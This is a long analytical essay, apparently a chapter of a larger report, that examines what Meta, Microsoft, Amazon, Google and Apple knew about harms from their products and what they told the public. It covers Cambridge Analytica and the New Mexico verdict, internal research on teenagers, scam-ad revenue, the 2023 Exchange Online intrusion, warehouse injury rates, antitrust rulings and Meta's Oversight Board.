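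The FBI counted at least 12,600 minors who were victims of this kind of extortion between October 2021 and March 2023. Most were boys, and the FBI linked the extortion to at least 20 suicides. Contact by predators is more common. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites a study for the Australian government in which about 14% of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behaviour.

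Investigators could read the messages, so concluding that the extortion harmed DeMay doesn't require knowing Instagram's average effect on mood. The platform's contribution still needs evidence, because criminals also use text messages and other apps. But a service that lets strangers write to a boy and see his list of friends gives an extortionist a way to reach him and a threat to use against him.

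Platforms can restrict messages from strangers and hide minors' lists of friends even if researchers never agree about social media's average effect on teenagers' mental health. Those protections depend on the platform knowing who is a minor, and a child who claims to be an adult may get an adult's settings. Of the Australian children who kept their accounts, 37.1% told eSafety that they had given their age as 16 or over.

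## What did the companies know, and what did they tell the public?

A platform can study its users far more closely than outside researchers can, because it holds their records and controls what they see. Its managers may therefore learn of a harm years before a journal publishes anything about it. Leaks and lawsuits have revealed more about what Meta knew than about what its rivals knew. In three cases, enough is public to compare what Meta knew with what it was saying at the time.

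### A quiz and 87 million profiles

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, put a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" on Facebook. About 270,000 people took it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and later for Donald Trump's.

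Kogan collected the data without breaking into Facebook, whose rules allowed him to collect it and only barred him from passing it on. Mark Zuckerberg later testified that users "had to grant the app developer permission" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Department of Justice presents Mark Zuckerberg deposition*). That was true of the people who took the quiz, but most of the 87 million were their friends, who had never seen the request.

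Facebook knew of the transfer by December 2015, when The Guardian reported it. The company removed the app and had Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the people affected until April 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee had gone to the press. In the meantime it told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, without saying that this had already happened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also accused Facebook of telling reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook paid $100 million in July 2019 to settle those charges, without admitting them.

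On the same day, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, about a month of the company's revenue. The penalty settled charges that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data, according to ICPEN's *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and Sweeping New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook*. Facebook again admitted nothing, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Shareholders later sued Zuckerberg and other directors for failing to enforce the 2012 order. The two sides settled in July 2025, soon after testimony began, so the public learned little about what the directors had known.

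In September 2015, three months before The Guardian's article, a Facebook employee called Cambridge Analytica a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company". The employee suspected the firm of scraping public pages, and when Facebook released the messages in 2019, it said this was a separate matter from Kogan's data. The remark therefore does not prove that Facebook already knew about that data.

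### Did the data change votes?

New Mexico's lawyers told jurors in 2026 that advertisements based on the data were meant to lower Democratic turnout, The Business Journal (2026) reported. The evidence that they had any effect is weak. Britain's data protection regulator seized Cambridge Analytica's computers and reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used familiar methods. Some of the firm's staff had worried that its sales pitch exaggerated what it could do.

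The best evidence that such targeting can work comes from a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who matched Facebook advertisements to personality traits inferred from users' likes. In one experiment, they advertised cosmetics to about 3.1 million women. Matched advertisements led to roughly 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, but only 390 women, about one in 8,000, bought anything. Changing a vote for president is probably harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

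### Twenty-six statements in Santa Fe

Most US states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims in August 2026 for about $459 million. New Mexico, which had sued in 2021, went to trial that September. The jury considered 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives and found 26 of them wilfully deceptive, according to *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026). Nine of the 26 were about the company's response to Cambridge Analytica, and others concerned hate speech, violence and misinformation.

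The judge, Francis Mathew, found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it had promised to tell users when apps misused their data. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Facebook notified users about two apps out of thousands, although apps linked to misuse had reached the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. Mathew also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote, about a privacy change, that users should be able to adjust their settings "but obviously don't encourage it".

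Meta's lawyers answered that the state had picked inflammatory lines from longer conversations in which executives later reached agreement, and that the evidence was out of date. Since the scandal, the company had spent millions on an investigation and banned about 120 developers responsible for some 80,000 apps, according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico, Facebook make opening arguments in state's latest case*. The defence partly succeeded. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors found the state had not proved that the company's claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, were false.

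The number of violations came from multiplying statements by their possible audience. Eleven of the statements had appeared in major news outlets, and for each of these the jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly one per resident of the state. The other 15 had gone out through the company's own channels, and for those it used an estimate of the state's Facebook users:

11 × 2,100,000 + 15 × 1,386,648 = 43,899,720

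So the jury in effect counted each Facebook user 26 times and everyone else 11 times. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219.5 billion. On 21 October Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, which is about $570 per violation, or about $18,000 for each Facebook user in New Mexico. Meta had proposed at most $3.45 billion.

The verdict is strong evidence that Facebook misled the public, but not of how much harm the deception did. Meta's lawyers stress that the jury never found that any particular New Mexican saw the statements. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that the law professor Peter Ormerod considers this the penalty's weakest point. Eric Goldman, who had defended the result in the Rohingya case, asked them how many times a single person can be duped by the same entity.

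Meta also argues that the law doesn't protect people who weren't using Facebook. Excluding them would remove only about 18% of the violations, so a $25 billion penalty would remain far below the legal maximum. An appeal court ruling that allowed only one violation per Facebook user would matter more, because it would reduce the maximum to $6.9 billion.

Meta intends to appeal both the verdict and the penalty, which its chief legal officer calls a "tax on speech". *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has set aside an undisclosed sum and may have to post a bond. The state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years. Meanwhile, interest on the penalty accrues at 15% a year, or about $3.75 billion. Mathew has yet to rule on whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.

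### What Meta's researchers found about young users

Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September, and Amnesty used them in its report on Myanmar. The most quoted line in the documents came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

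The slide left out the fact that researchers had asked only teenagers who already had a particular problem whether Instagram made it better, worse or no different. Among girls with body-image problems, about 32% said worse and 22% said better. Facebook replied that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It added that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. Those are fair corrections to the headlines, but they don't explain why the company kept the body-image findings to itself.

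In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that research showed social apps could have mental health benefits when people used them to connect with others. A presentation to him in 2020 had cited the research on girls' body image. In August 2021 two senators asked Facebook for its internal findings on young people's mental health, and the company did not provide them. Zuckerberg's statement to Congress was defensible, but anyone who relied on it would not have known what worried his researchers.

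For a later study, Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined what Instagram had shown them over three months. According to Reuters, which obtained the results in October 2025, 223 of them often felt bad about their bodies after using the app. Posts that the researchers classed as close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what this group saw, compared with 3.3% for the rest. The researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether the posts or the bad feelings came first, since unhappy teenagers may look for such posts. Meta said the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

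Project Mercury, a study that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen around 2020, came closer to testing cause and effect. It became public in November 2025 through a brief by American school districts suing the company. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Staff had suggested that bad press about the company had biased participants, but one researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would look like the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

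Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that people who believe Facebook is bad for them will feel better when they quit. The objection is sound, but it applies to nearly every published trial of this kind. Meta itself took part in the experiments before the 2020 election, which used the same basic method. Their results on users' emotional state came out in 2025. A flawed method would have been a good reason to publish the findings with a warning, or to run a better study.

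In December 2020, senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression. Facebook answered no. That may have been literally true, because Mercury, the company's experiment on depression, was not designed to study teenage girls. But the answer gave the senators no hint that the company had run the experiment.

Lawyers in a 2026 trial in Los Angeles introduced another unpublished study, Project MYST, for which Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Parental supervision had little association with how well teenagers said they kept track of their own use, although Meta had been promoting parental controls as a protection. Meta's lawyers replied that the survey measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted.

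The school districts' brief also contained testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being. She said that when she joined in 2020, the company didn't suspend an account for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" until its 17th violation. The brief presented this as a 17-strike policy for sex trafficking. The category she named is broader, since an adult who advertises sex for money isn't necessarily a trafficker or a victim. But a limit that high could leave traffickers on Instagram for a long time, and she called it very high by industry standards. Meta says it now removes accounts for trafficking after one violation. Its reply doesn't dispute that the old threshold existed.

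In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and children's mental health, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta says it has been open about how hard it is to find harmful content and the people behind it.

### What scam advertisements were worth

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraud. In late 2024, staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. That figure included ads for illegal gambling and banned medical products, though people often repeat it as the revenue from scams alone. A narrower estimate, covering only ads with clear signs of fraud, was about $7 billion a year. Meta showed roughly 15 billion of these ads a day, or four or five to each daily user.

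Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements. Suppose the software gives 100 advertisers a score of 90%, and the scores are accurate. Then 90 are criminals and 10 are honest, and all 100 stay. A cut-off of 95% makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser is at least 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one:

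0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

The higher price does drive some fraudsters away. But those who remain pay Meta more for each advertisement, and their victims get none of the money.

A document from November 2024 compared the fines Meta expected, up to $1 billion, with its revenue from the scam advertisements most likely to cause it legal trouble, which was $3.5 billion every six months. Less than two months of that revenue would cover the fines. Another document said that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

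Stone said that the documents gave a "selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive, because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Those numbers suggest real effort, although reports can also fall because people stop bothering to make them.

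In another report that December, Reuters said that a Meta team working on Chinese advertisers had cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then paused the team's work after what a document described as follow-up from Zuckerberg, and the share was back at 16% by the middle of 2025. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded. Even so, the team had shown that Meta could cut the share by about half within months.

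According to the other report, Meta staff worked out which search terms Japanese regulators were likely to use in the company's public library of advertisements, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the scams they found. Meta replied that an advertisement removed from the library is also gone from its apps, so the searches protected users. They did, but they also meant that the advertisements officials saw contained fewer scams than the rest of Meta's advertisements.

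After the first report, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, relying partly on the documents. Rijo notes that the August 2026 settlement with other states did not resolve the territory's lawsuit.

### How far to trust the documents

An internal document is good evidence of what its author believed and told certain colleagues on a certain date, but the author may have been wrong. Meta's estimate of its scam revenue, for example, could be too high if a fraud team wanted a bigger budget, or too low if managers wanted to avoid trouble. One researcher's slide is also weak evidence of what the chief executive knew, unless other records show that it reached him.

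Selection causes a bigger problem. Suppose a company runs 2,000 studies of a harmless product, and 5% of them, or 100, produce an alarming result by chance. A company that ran as many studies of a dangerous product might have 600 alarming results. A plaintiff's lawyer who shows a jury the worst 40 could have much the same exhibits in either case. To tell the two companies apart, the jury would need to know how many studies each ran and what the rest of those studies found.

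This objection is strong against the slide about body image but weak against the 95% threshold. A survey result is one finding among many, and the others might contradict it. But a rule about when to ban an advertiser either was in force or wasn't, and documents on other subjects wouldn't change that. The same is true of the company's promise to notify users, which it kept for two apps. Meta can also correct a misleading selection of documents more easily than anyone else, because it has them all. In 2021 it published two of the slide decks on teenagers, with its own notes, and readers could then see the missing condition.

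Trials are a better test than leaks because the company can show the jury the rest of a conversation. Meta did so in Santa Fe and still lost on 26 statements. The briefs that made Project Mercury and the 17 strikes public are accusations by one side, and Reuters chose which parts of the fraud documents to report. These limits don't justify dismissing either source, particularly where Meta confirms the basic facts and disputes only what they mean.

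Publicity also gives companies a reason to stop studying the harm their products do. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told the Senate that after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers restricted research on children in virtual reality and had evidence of harm deleted. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on safety and related subjects since 2022. Fewer documents have been published from Meta's rivals, but that is poor evidence that their products are safer, because a company that never studies a harm has no research on it to leak.

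## What does the record look like outside social media?

The evidence so far may mainly reflect one badly run company, Meta, or one business model, advertising. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple help test this because they earn most of their income from paying customers. Those customers can stop paying, which ought to discipline a company more than the irritation of free users does.

### How intruders read American officials' email

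In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing. The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations, all on Exchange Online, an email service that Microsoft runs in its own data centres. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate serious breaches.

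The intruders didn't need anyone's password. When a person logs in, the service gives her browser a token, a small piece of data that vouches for her on later visits. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. Whoever holds the key can therefore make a token in anybody's name. The group had somehow obtained one of Microsoft's keys, and three mistakes made it far more useful than it should have been:

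1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off.
2. Staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. After this work contributed to a large outage in 2021, they stopped replacing them at all, and Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys still in use.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a software flaw it also worked for business and government ones.

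With the key and the flaw together, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The State Department noticed first, through an alert its staff had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. An agency with a cheaper licence would not have had that log. Microsoft agreed that July to give customers more of these logs at no extra charge.

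The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Its best evidence was that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. Those companies sold similar services under similar commercial pressure, so it is hard to argue that the protections cost too much.

Microsoft's public account was also wrong for months. In a September 2023 post, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Staff soon realized they had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted this to the Board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. It had called the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft knew how the thieves got in could not judge their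 own risk. Microsoft still didn't know how they got in when the Board finished its review. However, the Board credited the company with full cooperation.

### Did Microsoft's reforms work?

Microsoft began a company-wide security programme in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's review. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in May 2024 to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Bill Gates had sent employees much the same instruction in 2002.

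By April 2025 the programme had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as making significant progress. These figures describe a large effort, but Microsoft assesses its own progress, and the figures don't measure how often intruders get in. The Board can't check Microsoft's claims because the Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025).

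In July 2025 hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers run themselves. Microsoft issued a patch on 8 July, but the attackers got around it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that an emergency update followed on 20 July. The attackers hit more than 400 servers, according to SecurityWeek's *ToolShell Attacks Hit 400+ SharePoint Servers, US Government Victims Named*. Microsoft identified three groups based in China, one of which was using the flaws to spread ransomware.

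The victims included the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Its parent department said it was "minimally impacted" and knew of no loss of sensitive information. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that engineers in China had maintained this software for years, but did not find that they had any part in the attack. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised them and that it was moving the work elsewhere.

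SharePoint is an imperfect test of the reforms, because the Board had examined the login system for Microsoft's cloud, while the SharePoint flaws were in older software on customers' machines. Every large software company also ships some flaws. But Microsoft knew about these ones and only partly fixed them, which suggests that by 2025 it was not yet fully applying its new priorities to its older products. Microsoft urged customers to move to the online version, which also earns it more money.

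### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

At Amazon, the people who get hurt are mostly its workers, and the company employs more than 740,000 people in its American warehouses. In December 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of Amazon, published the results of an 18-month investigation. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) concluded that Amazon knew its pace of work injured people and rejected changes that would have slowed it.

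US employers must record injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to time off or a change of duties. To compare workplaces of different sizes, officials calculate:

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 stands for 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with 500 full-time workers puts in a million hours a year, so 33 injuries there would give a rate of 6.6 per 100 workers. The committee's staff calculated Amazon's rate from the company's filings with OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and took the comparison from official statistics:

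| Year | Amazon, all warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison, and even so its rate was higher every year. The average for American warehouses of all sizes in 2023 was lower still, at 4.8. The committee's main objection is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people in the large warehouses and so is largely comparing itself with itself. Suppose Amazon's rate in large warehouses were 6 and everyone else's 3. The average would be:

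0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4

Amazon would then look only 11% worse than average despite being twice as dangerous as its competitors. When the committee excluded Amazon from the comparison group, Amazon's actual rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

Amazon replied that the warehouses it includes in this comparison have 1,400 workers on average, so large warehouses are the right benchmark. In its separate sorting and delivery network, its 2023 rate was 6.3, against an industry average of 9.7. It is fair to compare warehouses of similar size, but doing so doesn't resolve the objection that Amazon dominates the group. The sorting and delivery figures support Amazon's complaint that the committee ignored part of its business.

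Amazon also points out that its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. It says deliveries sped up because it stored goods closer to customers, not because it pushed workers harder. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the rate in 2023 was almost the same as in 2020. A national trend in delivery times also can't show whether lifting 300 boxes an hour is safer than lifting 400.

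During the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers who missed speed targets and gave people more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria found lower injury risks under both policies and asked the company to keep them. Senior managers refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery, and told the team to look for ways to maximize productivity without raising injuries. In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a worker could pick items off shelves before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon did not limit workers to that number.

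Amazon says its economists found Soteria's methods flawed, and that Elderwand's pilot tested forced breaks and found them ineffective. Soteria may have overstated the effect, because the pandemic changed much besides discipline. But Elderwand's pilot did not test the limit on repetitions. Amazon gave the committee only 285 documents and no internal emails, so its criticism of the studies is hard to check.

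Amazon's strongest evidence comes from Washington state, where regulators had cited it over the pace of work. After six weeks of testimony, including some about Soteria, a judge ruled that the regulators had not proved the pace hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling weakens the committee's claim about the cause of the injuries, but a failure to prove a hazard at particular sites does not prove that the work is safe. Amazon's high injury rate is well established, but how much of it is due to speed is less certain.

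### Google and Apple in court

The main cases against Google and Apple concern competition rather than injury. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine on devices. The Department of Justice (2025) described a self-reinforcing cycle. Default placement brought Google more searches, which brought more advertising money and more data for improving its results. The money then paid for the next round of deals.

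In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. His judgment, which lasts six years, bans exclusive contracts and requires Google to share some search data with qualified rivals, but still lets it pay for default placement. Both sides have appealed. Mulholland (2026) sets out Google's position in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, saying that people use Google "because they want to, not because they’re forced to". The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

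The second case concerned the software behind advertisements on other companies' websites. A news site manages its advertising space with a program called an ad server and sells the space through an exchange where advertisers bid. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied its two products, so publishers who wanted one effectively had to take the other. Google said it would appeal. On 2 September 2026 she declined to break up the business and instead adopted new rules for Google's auctions, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026).

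Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and lost most of its case. The court did not find Apple to be a monopolist, but in 2021 it ruled that Apple had broken a California law on unfair competition by stopping apps from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let apps link to other ways to pay. Apple did so in 2024 but charged 27% on purchases made through the links. Apple usually took $3 of a $10 purchase made inside an app. It took $2.70 if the customer paid through a link, and a card processor might charge another 30 cents, which would leave the developer with no savings.

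In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, banned the fee, and wrote that an Apple finance executive had lied under oath. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but told her to reconsider what commission Apple could charge, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's argument that a court can't punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order, according to TechSpot's *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court* (2026).

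### Why dissatisfied customers stay

Nobody gets a bad back from an overpriced advertisement. The competition cases matter here mainly because they help to explain why paying customers don't discipline these companies as much as one might expect. Roughly, a customer stays as long as:

harm to her < cost of switching + advantage over the next best product

If switching is hard or the alternatives are poor, a company can let the harm grow quite a lot before customers leave. Mehta cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue, and he treated this as evidence of monopoly power. Google may have earned its advantage over its rivals, as it argues, or protected it by paying to keep them off phones, but customers stay in both cases.

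Governments can also find it hard to stop using a product, even when they can't confirm that it is secure. Starting in 2020, federal reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how GCC High, its cloud service for sensitive government data, encrypted information in transit. The reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. Microsoft said that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that the government had no clear standard for the diagrams. In late 2024 the reviewers still had a "lack of confidence in assessing" the product's security, but they authorized it, largely because agencies across Washington already used it.

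Being able to leave doesn't protect people if the company can easily replace them. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce had been turning over at about 150% a year, so many workers quit and Amazon hired others. Shoppers had little reason to leave on the workers' behalf, since they were getting their parcels sooner.

### When the customer is a government

Sometimes the harm comes from how a customer uses the product. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three months earlier Microsoft had said that it had found no evidence in its own review that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

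In a new review, Microsoft found evidence for parts of the reporting, and on 25 September it cut off some of the unit's services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", as quoted in JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to supply other products to Israel's defence ministry.

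Here a private company restrained a state, which that state's own cloud provider would probably not have done. But Microsoft acted only after journalists found what its own review had missed. Its terms of service also bind only its own customers, and it can change them, much as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's decision inconvenienced the unit but may have done little for the people on the recordings.

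### What belongs to feeds, and what doesn't

Some of the harms in the earlier cases depend on advertising-funded feeds. Engagement-based ranking, the compulsive scrolling it can encourage and the spread of strangers' posts to millions of people are problems of Facebook, YouTube, X and TikTok. Exchange Online and Amazon's warehouses don't make money by holding people's attention, so rules about feeds would not help Amazon's pickers.

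Other failures recur in cases that don't involve a social media feed. Amazon's managers rejected changes that their own staff had recommended, because the changes would slow the work. Meta made a similar choice when it limited how much revenue its fraud team could give up. Microsoft's case is less clear. Nobody has shown that its managers knew the old key was dangerous, but they let key replacement lapse after it caused an outage that customers noticed. All three companies also gave the public a more reassuring account than their own information supported. In each case the company saved money or trouble, and much of the harm fell on people who had little power to make it change.

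These cases all ended in scandal, so they don't show how common such failures are. Mining companies, carmakers and drug companies have had similar failures, so the explanation that owners gain while others are harmed may apply to large companies in general, not just technology companies. Better management may also prevent some of these failures, since the cloud providers that protected their keys properly were private companies too, with shareholders and sales targets much like Microsoft's.

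## Have the companies kept their promises to restrain themselves?

A well-run company could avoid some of these failures by adopting rules before anyone forces it to. Self-regulation means the rules, boards and pledges that companies adopt and enforce themselves. A pledge may win back customers or staff who distrust the company, or persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. A board of outsiders can also take the blame for decisions that will anger someone either way.

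The weakness of such promises is that the managers who make them can usually take them back. Roughly, a company has a commercial reason to keep a promise as long as:

cost of keeping it < chance that outsiders notice a breach × loss if they do

Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $50 million a year, and breaking it would lose the company $200 million in business if outsiders found out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is $40 million, so breaking the promise is cheaper. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is $100 million, so keeping it is cheaper. A company can also withdraw the promise openly. That usually brings only criticism, whereas Facebook faced a deception case in New Mexico over promises it had not kept.

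### A court that Meta built for itself

Mark Zuckerberg first suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook in April 2018, a little over a week before Congress questioned him about Cambridge Analytica. The resulting Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to it after Meta removes their post or leaves up one they reported. The Board's ruling on that post binds Meta, at least under the charter Meta wrote. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days.

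Meta's Oversight Board has more independence than its critics expected. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) reports that Meta put $130 million into an independent trust and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't withdraw that money if it dislikes a ruling, though it can decline to renew the funding. In May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028, according to *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (Reuters, 2026).

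But the Board's powers are narrow. Douek, a law professor at Stanford, notes that it can't review Meta's decisions about advertising, groups, amplification or the design of its apps. It therefore can't review much of the trouble described so far, including engagement-based ranking and scam advertisements. She compares the Board to courts in authoritarian states, which may be fairly independent as long as they avoid what matters most to the ruler. The Board's powers have grown a little since she wrote. It began reviewing account bans in 2026, and MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that it soon raised "serious questions" about how Meta carries them out.

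It also hears very few cases. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 full decisions, so most of its influence has to come through its recommendations.

Meta has obeyed the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and answered its recommendations, as promised, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its own first five years. The review also gives examples of the Board making a measurable difference. After the Board objected to Meta's removal of a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Meta allowed it, and posts containing the slogan rose by 29% on the Instagram accounts that the Board tracked. Meta also sped up its reviews of posts by high-profile users, which had sometimes stayed online for weeks despite breaking the rules.

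The same review puts the share of recommendations that Meta has implemented at 75% of more than 300. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave a similar figure, 74%, but it included recommendations still in progress and those that Meta said it was already following. The choice of what to count matters a great deal. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table, lists 24 that the company answered between January and early August 2026:

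| Meta's answer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Will implement in full | 4 |
| Will implement in part | 11 |
| Still assessing feasibility | 3 |
| Already does this | 4 |
| Refuses | 2 |

Meta accepted 17% of them in full, but 92% if one counts everything except a refusal.

In 2022 Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* expresses sympathy for the withdrawal, since Russia had been threatening technology companies' staff for months. But critics had always feared that Meta would decide for itself if the stakes were high enough.

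### Meta loosens its rules

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and would loosen its rules on hateful speech worldwide. The new rules let users call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta also stopped scanning for less severe violations and focused its software on terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no error rates.

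The Board learned of the changes at the same time as the public. That April it made 17 recommendations about them, including that Meta remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules. In August 2026, more than a year after its first reply, Meta still listed that recommendation under "Assessing Feasibility".

Meta's first figures after the change were mixed. It reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%. But Meta measures both mistakes and violations against its current rules. A post calling gay people mentally ill broke those rules in December but not in February, so the figures don't measure how much abuse people saw.

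Meta replaced the American fact-checkers with Community Notes, which it based on a system at X. Volunteers write a note under a misleading post, other volunteers rate it, and software publishes it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's version fits this model to the ratings:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If a note appeals mainly to conservative raters and not to liberal ones, the last term accounts for the pattern and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. A note that both sides rate well gets a high helpfulness score, and it appears if that score is above a threshold. This makes it hard for one political side to publish notes on its own. The method also assumes that a society divides along a single line, which poorly describes a country divided by language, religion and ethnicity at once.

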